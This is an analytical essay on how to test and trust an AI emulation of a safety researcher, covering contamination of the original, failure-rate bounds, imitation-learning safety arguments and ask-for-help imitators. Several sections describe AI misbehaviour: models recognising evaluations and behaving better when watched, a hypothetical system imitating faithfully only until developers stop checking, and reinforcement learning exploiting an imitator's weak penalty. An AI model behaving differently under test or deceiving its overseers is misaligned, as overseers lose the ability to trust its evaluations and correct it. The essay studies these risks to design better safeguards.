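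The original and her emulation can also converge in style. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) notes that AI models tend towards certain word choices, tones and rhetorical patterns. Earlier studies that Bhat and colleagues cite found that people who write with AI suggestions use shorter sentences, more predictable language and more stock phrases. An original who drafts with her emulation may pick up habits from its base model, and then find it harder to tell its answers from her own.

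The organisers can check for this with the style classifier they use to test their editing. They can train it to separate her older papers from the emulation's answers, then see whether it starts to label her new writing as the emulation's. That wouldn't prove the emulation was responsible, since any AI writing tool could have the same effect.

### What retraining does

Contamination becomes harder to detect when the builders retrain the emulation on the original researcher's recent writing. Some of that writing contains ideas she got from the emulation, so the emulation is trained on its own ideas. Bhat and colleagues raise the more general concern that future models will probably train on text people wrote with AI help, which may entrench the models' biases. The effect could be stronger for an emulation, because one person's recent papers are a small body of text and she may have written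 most of them with the same system.

In the next table, the researcher again starts by arguing by contradiction on 10% of problems and the emulation on 80%. Each year, the builders retrain the emulation, which moves it halfway towards her current habits. In one version, the emulation doesn't influence her, while in the other, she moves a fifth of the way towards it each year before the retraining.

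| | Her share, no influence | Emulation's share | Gap | Her share, with influence | Emulation's share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10% | 80% | 70 | 10% | 80% | 70 |
| After 1 year | 10% | 45% | 35 | 24% | 52% | 28 |
| After 2 years | 10% | 28% | 18 | 30% | 41% | 11 |
| After 3 years | 10% | 19% | 9 | 32% | 36% | 4 |

The gap closes in both versions, and it closes faster when she is contaminated. In the first version, the emulation is moving toward her original 10%. In the second, she and the emulation are converging on about 33%, more than three times her original habit. An organiser who looked only at how well the two agree would still prefer the second emulation.

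The speeds in this example are invented, and nobody appears to have measured the whole loop with one person and one model. The experiments cover only her side of the loop, over minutes or days.

The builders can weaken the loop by training only on work she did without the emulation. But if she uses it every day, she may soon produce no such work, and the emulation will then fall behind her real changes of mind.

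### What the safeguards can do

**Sealed and dated reference answers.** The original writes answers to a set of problems before she first uses the emulation, and someone else keeps them. The organisers can also publish a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would no longer match the file if anyone edited it. Sealing stops her from changing an answer later because she has come to think she was already close to the emulation's idea. Only answers written before her first use are free of its influence, and full solutions take days each, so the organisers may have to settle for one-hour plans on most of the problems. The builders must not train the emulation on any of these answers.

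Zindulka and colleagues recommend that people who work with AI keep revision histories, save drafts along the way, and note where ideas came from, because they can't rely on memory. For an emulation, the software should log everything it shows the researcher, not just what she accepts, since Bhat and colleagues found that suggestions influenced what people wrote about even when they didn't accept the words. The log will still miss what reaches her indirectly, for example through a student who uses the emulation and repeats its idea in a meeting. It also can't show which of the things she saw affected her.

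The organisers can measure contamination by varying the researcher's exposure to the emulation. They could list topics, choose half at random, and block the emulation from discussing those with her for a year. If it then matches her new answers on 65% of problems from the open topics and 50% from the blocked ones, the difference suggests that she has moved towards it. With 20 problems from each half, a difference of 15 points could easily be chance, and the organisers would need about 150 from each for a fairly clear result. The method also underestimates contamination that spreads between topics, because she will also use a proof strategy she learned on an open topic on the blocked ones.

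**Fresh problems.** New problems prevent her from remembering the emulation's answer to a particular question, but not from picking up a general habit from the emulation. In the proof strategies example, the emulation would still pass the 2027 test even if every problem were new.

Comparing each new version of the emulation with the sealed 2026 answers shows whether it still resembles the researcher of 2026. The organisers should also freeze a copy of the emulation. The copy can't improve, so if it matches her 2027 answers much better than it matched her 2026 answers, on problems of similar difficulty, she has become more like it.

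Colleagues who have never used the emulation can help show whether she changed only because the whole field did. Suppose that a few such colleagues in her specialism went from arguing by contradiction on 10% of problems to 25% in the same year, while she went from 10% to 80%. Her rise is 55 points larger than theirs, and the emulation is the most likely explanation for the difference. With so few people, the comparison is rough. Colleagues who read her papers will also pick up some of the emulation's ideas from her, and if the emulation becomes popular, it will be hard to find anyone who hasn't used it.

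### Which year's researcher is the standard

The best date for the standard depends on the purpose of the test. If the aim is to show that the emulation copies the person who earned people's trust, the standard should be the researcher as she was just before she first used it. She had earned her record of good judgement by then, and the emulation could not yet have influenced her.

Her sealed answers become less useful as a standard as she learns. Suppose that in 2028 another group shows her that her old proof about the monitoring method is wrong. An emulation will then match her 2026 answer only if it repeats the mistake. The organisers can let her attach a dated note saying what she now thinks and why, while leaving the sealed answer unchanged. If the log shows that she had read nothing by the emulation on the subject, they can treat the note as an ordinary change of mind and use the new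 answer. If she had, they should drop the problem from the test of resemblance, because her own account isn't reliable enough to settle whether the emulation influenced her.

The researcher as she is now is the right judge of an assistant that she will supervise, because she knows more than she did in 2026 and has to take responsibility for its answers. Her endorsement means that she has read an answer and accepts it, but it isn't independent support for the answer if the emulation taught her to think that way. The organisers therefore also need a reviewer who didn't learn that way of thinking from the emulation.

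The ideal standard would be the researcher as she would be today if she had never used the emulation. The organisers can only estimate that person's views from the sealed answers and from how unexposed colleagues have changed since, and the estimate gets worse every year. They can improve it a little by asking her to work without the emulation for some months before she writes new reference answers. This should reduce its influence on her wording and on details she half remembers, but probably not on a strategy she has made her own.

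## What passing the test shows about new problems

Suppose an emulation passes every part of the test. The original picks her own answer in only 76 of 150 pairs, endorses its answers as often as her own, and wrote her reference answers before she had read any of its work. People will now want to ask it questions she will never look at, since that is what they wanted it for. The argument for trusting it on those questions has four premises:

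1. The original can tell a good imitation of herself from a bad one.
2. The test problems resemble the ones people will ask about later.
3. The original's own answers to the later problems would deserve trust.
4. The emulation behaves in use as it did in the test.

If all four premises are true, the emulation's answers to new problems should be about as trustworthy as hers would be. Someone who gives each premise a 90% chance and treats them as independent should be only 66% confident that all four hold. If one is false, the emulation might still be reliable, but passing the test would no longer be the reason to think so.

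### The original can tell good imitation from bad

The controls in the test give the best evidence that the original notices differences in quality. She evidently does if she can pick out a general model's answers, rejects most of the planted errors and gives the same verdicts weeks apart. There is also reason to expect her to notice the worst answers. In Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, on Arbital, an evaluator guesses whether a human or a machine produced an action. The human is very unlikely to do anything catastrophic, so an evaluator who recognises a catastrophic action can infer that the machine produced it. Similarly, an original who would never advise a laboratory to switch off its monitoring will recognise that an answer giving that advice isn't hers.

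An emulation might win the researcher's approval without being able to reason as she does. Christiano expected AI systems to be very strong in some respects and weaker than people in others, so that they "may be able to manipulate the user while being unable to imitate them." A language model that writes persuasively but plans experiments badly would fit this description. The researcher will also miss most of the errors she shares with the emulation, however carefully she reads.

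Forced-choice trials answer part of this objection, because being persuasive doesn't help the emulation pass them. If it convinces her that an unfamiliar experiment is a good idea, she can still pick the other answer as her own. But the trials only cover problems that she and the emulation both answered, and both may find those fairly easy. Christiano's proposal has a similar limit, since it can teach a machine only what the machine and the human can each do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, they share no way of moving that the machine could learn. Similarly, an emulation that matches her on ordinary questions may be unable to match her on the hardest ones.

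### The test problems resemble the later ones

The organisers can make this premise plausible by drawing the test problems at random from the questions people want to ask. They can then use the results to estimate an upper limit on how often the emulation fails.

A failure here is an answer that would do serious harm if someone acted on it, and we assume for now that the original notices every failure. If the emulation fails on a share p of problems, the probability that it answers n problems without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 problems and a failure rate of 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if the emulation doesn't fail once in 300 problems, the organisers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. In general, the limit is roughly 3/n, a shortcut statisticians call the "rule of three".

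| Problems without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in 3,000 later answers at that rate | Time for her to solve the problems, at two days each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 285 | 60 days |
| 150 | 2% | 59 | 300 days |
| 300 | 1% | 30 | 600 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 3 | 27 years |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.3 | 273 years |

A single failure in 300 problems raises the limit to about 1.6%, and two failures raise it to 2.1%.

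A failure rate below 1% is good enough if the emulation suggests experiments that a colleague will check before running them, but not if one failure is very costly. Suppose a good answer is worth $2,000, and a wrong answer about whether a system is safe to release costs $10 million. In that case, the emulation does more harm than good unless it fails less than once in 5,000 answers. To show that it fails this rarely, the organisers would need about 15,000 problems without a failure, five times as many as the 3,000 questions they want it to answer.

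Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that people put up with one-in-ten chances of something going wrong but keep the chance of most truly devastating events below 1%. A rise from 1% to 2% should therefore worry us much less than a rise from one in a billion to 1%. A test with 300 problems can't distinguish an emulation that causes a disaster once in a billion answers from one that causes it once in a thousand.

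The limit also applies only to problems drawn from the same source as the test problems, in the same proportions. Suppose the emulation fails on 0.1% of problems of the kinds in the test, and on 20% of problems of a kind the organisers left out. It has a 74% chance of passing 300 test problems without a failure. If the missing kind later makes up a tenth of the problems, the emulation's overall failure rate will be about 2%, twice the reported limit.

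This is likely to happen with an emulated safety researcher, because people will ask about systems that didn't exist when she took the test. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains why an imitator may depart from the person it imitates in an unprecedented situation, however often the two have agreed before. The paper considers an ideal imitator that starts with every computer program that could describe a person's behaviour. It gives more weight to shorter programs, then shifts weight towards those that predict the person well.

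For any of those programs and any event that has never happened, such as a question about an AI system that has copied itself to another company's servers, there is another program that behaves identically until that event and completely differently afterwards. Both have predicted everything so far equally well, so the imitator's data can't distinguish them. The second program is longer only by its extra instructions. If those take 20 bits, the imitator has to give it at least about a millionth (2⁻²⁰) of the first program's weight.

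An imitator would rarely act on a one-in-a-million possibility. Cohen and his co-authors describe a danger that arises when builders also use reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn a reward, and rely on a penalty for departing from the imitator to keep the system in check. Training can find the unlikely behaviour and make it more likely. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, the penalty would total at most about 20 bits over the system's whole life, even if the person would never behave that way. An emulation trained to maximise its original's predicted ratings, as in *TIGER*, has roughly this design. When the team used reinforcement learning on a real language model, the trained model exploited the base model's tendency not to rule out simple behaviours. They call the results bad but not catastrophic.

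They also proved that simple unprecedented events never run out, and that the complexity of the simplest one yet to occur grows extremely slowly. Developers of self-driving cars see this in practice, since they keep finding new road conditions even after collecting enormous amounts of data.

The organisers can reply that they don't have to guess what people will ask. If they keep drawing random samples from the real requests, the limit applies to whatever people were asking during that period, including new kinds of question. But they will learn about a new kind only after the emulation has answered some questions of that kind.

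### The original's own answers would deserve trust

People who want to emulate a researcher usually have good reason to trust her. Every problem she has solved was once new to her, so her record is evidence of how she handles new problems.

Even an ordinary person's record may be enough to test for the most extreme failures. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that a system that learns to imitate humans would very likely not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anybody, and easy to tell from a person. Christiano had used a similar argument for his copycat, which would plot to seize power only if its user would in the same position.

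No human has had a realistic opportunity to control everyone else, so the fact that none has done it is weak evidence about what a person would do with the opportunity. The researcher's record is limited in the same way, on a smaller scale. She built it by working on a few problems a year, talking to colleagues, sleeping on difficult decisions, and dropping ideas when an experiment contradicted them. The emulation may have to answer a stranger's question in a minute, thousands of times a week, and her record doesn't show how good her judgement would be under those conditions.

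Organisers can test some of this. In Arbital's copy of *Against mimicry*, Christiano suggests making sense of what a person would do "in the AI's situation" by imagining that the person operates the AI by remote control. The organisers could do this literally by putting the original researcher behind the emulation's interface for a week, with the same requests from the same strangers, the same information and the same time limits. If she declines a fifth of the questions because she can't judge them properly in the time allowed, an emulation that answers all of them is not doing what she would do. If her answers under those conditions are poor, a perfect copy's answers will be poor too.

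### The emulation behaves in use as it did in the test

This premise seems the safest, because the emulation is the same program in both settings and doesn't get tired or bored. However, users will do things that the organisers didn't do in the test, such as arguing with the emulation's answers, adding misleading details, and continuing a conversation for hours. Wu's language models often abandoned their verdicts when a user disagreed, and an emulation might do the same where the original would not.

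Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a system can learn to predict a person without becoming like that person. Predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two large primes and publish the product followed by its factors, but a program that has to predict the factors from the product must work them out. An actress who knows someone well enough can also predict their mistakes and act them out without being as error-prone as they are. Since predicting human text is a different and harder task than being human, Yudkowsky would be surprised if models trained to do it ended up thinking as humans do.

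Some readers objected that this conclusion goes beyond the argument. Training a system to predict text doesn't settle what kind of system results, and it could still work by imitating. One reviewer also thought that by 2024 the question no longer mattered much in practice, because developers were also training models in many other ways.

Yudkowsky's argument implies that a pass is evidence of how well an emulated researcher plays the original. The emulation may repeat her characteristic mistake about independence while being able to recognize it as a mistake. If so, its answers could change when something prompts it to stop playing her, such as a user asking for "the correct answer" instead of hers. The new answers might be better, but the test would not be evidence about them.

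Yudkowsky has also argued that a system that can simulate a human planning towards a goal must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter don't think this makes an imitator dangerous. A planning routine takes a goal, a list of possible actions and an account of their effects, and returns a plan. If the system is working out how somebody would run a computer factory by email, the plan will include sending emails. But the routine only computes the plan, and no part of the system has a reason to send them. They add that an imitator only needs to simulate ordinary human planning, which is competent but a bit lazy and wouldn't use every resource in reach.

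### Models that recognise tests

An emulation might also behave differently in use because it can detect a test. Developers and independent evaluators have reported that the reasoning of some leading models mentions that a task looks like an evaluation, and that some models behave better when they take it for one. Researchers have also found that models, when asked, can often distinguish records of tests from records of ordinary use. A model may also detect a test without mentioning it. Nobody seems to have looked for this in an emulated researcher, but a blind review would be easy to recognise because the questions are self-contained, the word limits are strict, the notation is uniform and nobody asks a follow-up.

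The limit on the failure rate is much weaker if the emulation recognises test problems. Suppose it never fails when it recognises a test problem and fails on 5% of other problems. If it recognises 270 of 300 test problems, it has a 21% chance of answering the other 30 without a failure. If it recognises 297, the chance is 86%. In both cases it would fail about 150 times in 3,000 real questions, although the organisers reported a limit of 30.

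The system need not intend to deceive anyone. It may have learned from its training that questions in a certain format call for more care. The more worrying possibility is that it has a goal of its own and imitates the person faithfully only until its developers stop checking. Cohen and Hutter examine this argument, which they adapt from a 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues about a different type of AI system, and give two reasons to doubt it for systems that learn only by imitation:

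- **What the system could believe.** To plan this way, some part of the system would have to believe that its choices during training affect a world that continues afterwards. Training it to predict a person gives it no reason to believe that, because its choices have never had a visible effect beyond the current prediction.
- **Whether the goal would survive training.** While the developers are training the system, the scheming part has nothing to do except approve the output of the part that imitates the human. "A rock could do that", they write, so further training should turn it into something more useful.

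They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how developers design the system. It also applies to fewer emulations than it seems to, since Cohen and Hutter exempt only imitation learners and think that systems trained to plan for the long term and be as competent as possible pose a real danger. Most builders will start from a leading language model, which developers have already trained with reinforcement learning.

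The organisers can respond with random audits of ordinary use, since the emulation can't predict which answers they will check. Audits wouldn't protect them from a system that behaves well until the rare request where one bad answer achieves so much that being caught later doesn't matter.

### Letting the emulation ask

The builders could also have the emulation stop and consult the original when it is unsure. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues proved a guarantee for an imitator that does this, which holds even when nobody can undo a mistake and start again.

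Their imitator keeps a list of candidate descriptions of the person it imitates, each weighted by how well it has predicted that person. It considers a candidate only if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that candidate and all the likelier ones. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of these considered candidates gives, and takes the action with that probability. With the remaining probability, it asks the person.

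Suppose two serious candidates disagree about which experiment the invented researcher would choose.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B | Experiment C | Ask her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Candidate 2 | 50% | 10% | 40% | |
| What the imitator does | 50% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

If one of the serious candidates describes her correctly, the imitator is never more likely to choose a given experiment by itself than she is, so it can't do anything on its own that she would never do. The correct description always stays among the serious candidates with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If α is a thousandth of w, that probability is at least 99.9%. The imitator also asks her less and less often as it learns.

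Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million candidate descriptions of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked her for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client quit. Clients needed a restaurant in about three of every eight steps, so it asked her about roughly 4% of the recommendations.

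Cohen and his co-authors' main theorem is that if an event would be extremely unlikely with the person in charge, it is also unlikely with the imitator in charge. For a real emulation, the guarantee is too loose to use. With ten possible actions, a starting weight of 1% and α at a thousandth of that, the formula gives a useful limit even for one decision only if the event's probability with the person in charge has about a million zeros after the decimal point. The travel agent simulation went much better than the formula guarantees, and they think that they or others could make the guarantee much tighter.

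The theorem also needs assumptions that an emulated researcher would strain:

- **The list includes the correct description of her.** Cohen and colleagues say this is often unrealistic, because a computer model of a person will never match that person exactly.
- **Somebody can choose α well.** That means estimating how much weight the correct description had at the start, and they have no general advice on how to do it.
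- **Nobody reacts differently to the imitator than to the person.** If users trust an answer less when the emulation wrote it, or the original herself does, the theorem doesn't apply. She can change her mind as she learns, since the candidates can describe someone who does.

Others doubted that the imitator would ask rarely enough to be useful. One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 forum post announcing the result, described a case in which each wrong candidate first gives bad advice on a different decision. The imitator then has to ask about every decision, and the number of questions grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Cohen found the case far-fetched because most wrong candidates would make obvious mistakes early and drop out.

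Another commenter sketched a method in which the number of questions depends mainly on the ratio of the dangerous candidates' total weight to the correct candidate's weight. Christiano agreed that it worked for people who always act the same way in the same situation. But he thought there was a significant chance that the ratio was 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require more questions than anyone could answer.

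Builders can still use the idea without the guarantee. They could make five emulations of the same researcher, each from a different base model and a different selection of her papers, and send her any question on which the five disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which imitators that asked for help in similar ways needed few demonstrations and made few serious mistakes. But if all five emulations have learned the same false belief, they will agree, and she won't be sent the question.

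### What each result rules out

The results in this table assume the test sizes and pass marks from the earlier examples.

| Result | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| She can't pick out her own answers in 150 pairs | On problems like these, her true accuracy is probably below 60% | Whether she could tell by questioning the emulation, and whether it reasons as she does |
| She endorses both sets of answers equally often | She doesn't reject the emulation's answers much more often than her own | Whether the answers are right, especially where both make the same mistake |
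| She finds no failure in 300 answers | Failures that she can see occur in fewer than about 1% of problems from the same source | Rarer failures, new kinds of problem, and behaviour when no test is under way |
| She picks out her own answers | She can see a difference, or remembers what she wrote | Whether the emulation's answers are worse or better than hers |
| She endorses fewer of the emulation's answers | She disagrees with it more than with her earlier self | Which of them is right |

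If the emulation fails the test, its individual answers are worth checking before discarding it, since the researcher may have recognised it only because it never makes the arithmetic mistakes she does.

How much confidence a pass deserves also depends on how often builders succeed. The test with 150 pairs passes 80% of the emulations the researcher can't identify at all, and 5% of those she can identify 60% of the time. If half of all attempts produce the first kind and half the second, 94% of the emulations that pass will be of the first kind. If only one attempt in ten produces the first kind, the figure falls to 64%. Nobody knows the real success rate, but imitations of researchers' reasoning have done poorly so far, which suggests assuming a low one.

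### The same evidence about a human colleague

Research groups trust people on much less evidence than 300 answers without a failure. A laboratory may hire a postdoctoral researcher after reading three of her papers, hearing one talk and phoning two referees. Within a few months, her colleagues will rely on her judgement about problems that nobody mentioned at the interview.

Employers can judge from an interview how a candidate will handle new problems because they already know a lot about people. Someone who reasons well about one hard problem can usually reason well about a related one, and tends to notice when a question is outside her field. She fails in ways her colleagues have seen before, and she has a reputation to lose. Candidates know an interview is a test and behave better in it than they will at work, but employers have a fair idea of how much better. Nobody has comparable experience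 with emulated researchers, so the test has to supply the evidence that employers already have about people.

The consequences of being wrong also differ. If the new colleague judges 50 difficult questions a year and gets 1% of them wrong, she will make one serious mistake every two years, and the group will probably discover it before the next. If an emulation with the same failure rate answers 3,000 questions in a month, it will make about 30 mistakes before anyone has traced the first. Ten copies of one emulation will also share the same false beliefs, so they cannot correct each other as ten colleagues with different false beliefs can.

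In other ways an emulation is easier to trust than a person. Its users can ask it the same question a hundred times with small changes, read everything it has ever written for them, and keep a version that doesn't change. A group could use these advantages to extend trust gradually, as it does with new staff, starting with questions where a wrong answer would do little harm and be noticed soon, and moving to harder ones as the random audits accumulate.

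A group that wouldn't let its best researcher approve a dangerous experiment alone has no reason to let a copy of her do so, even if the copy is perfect.
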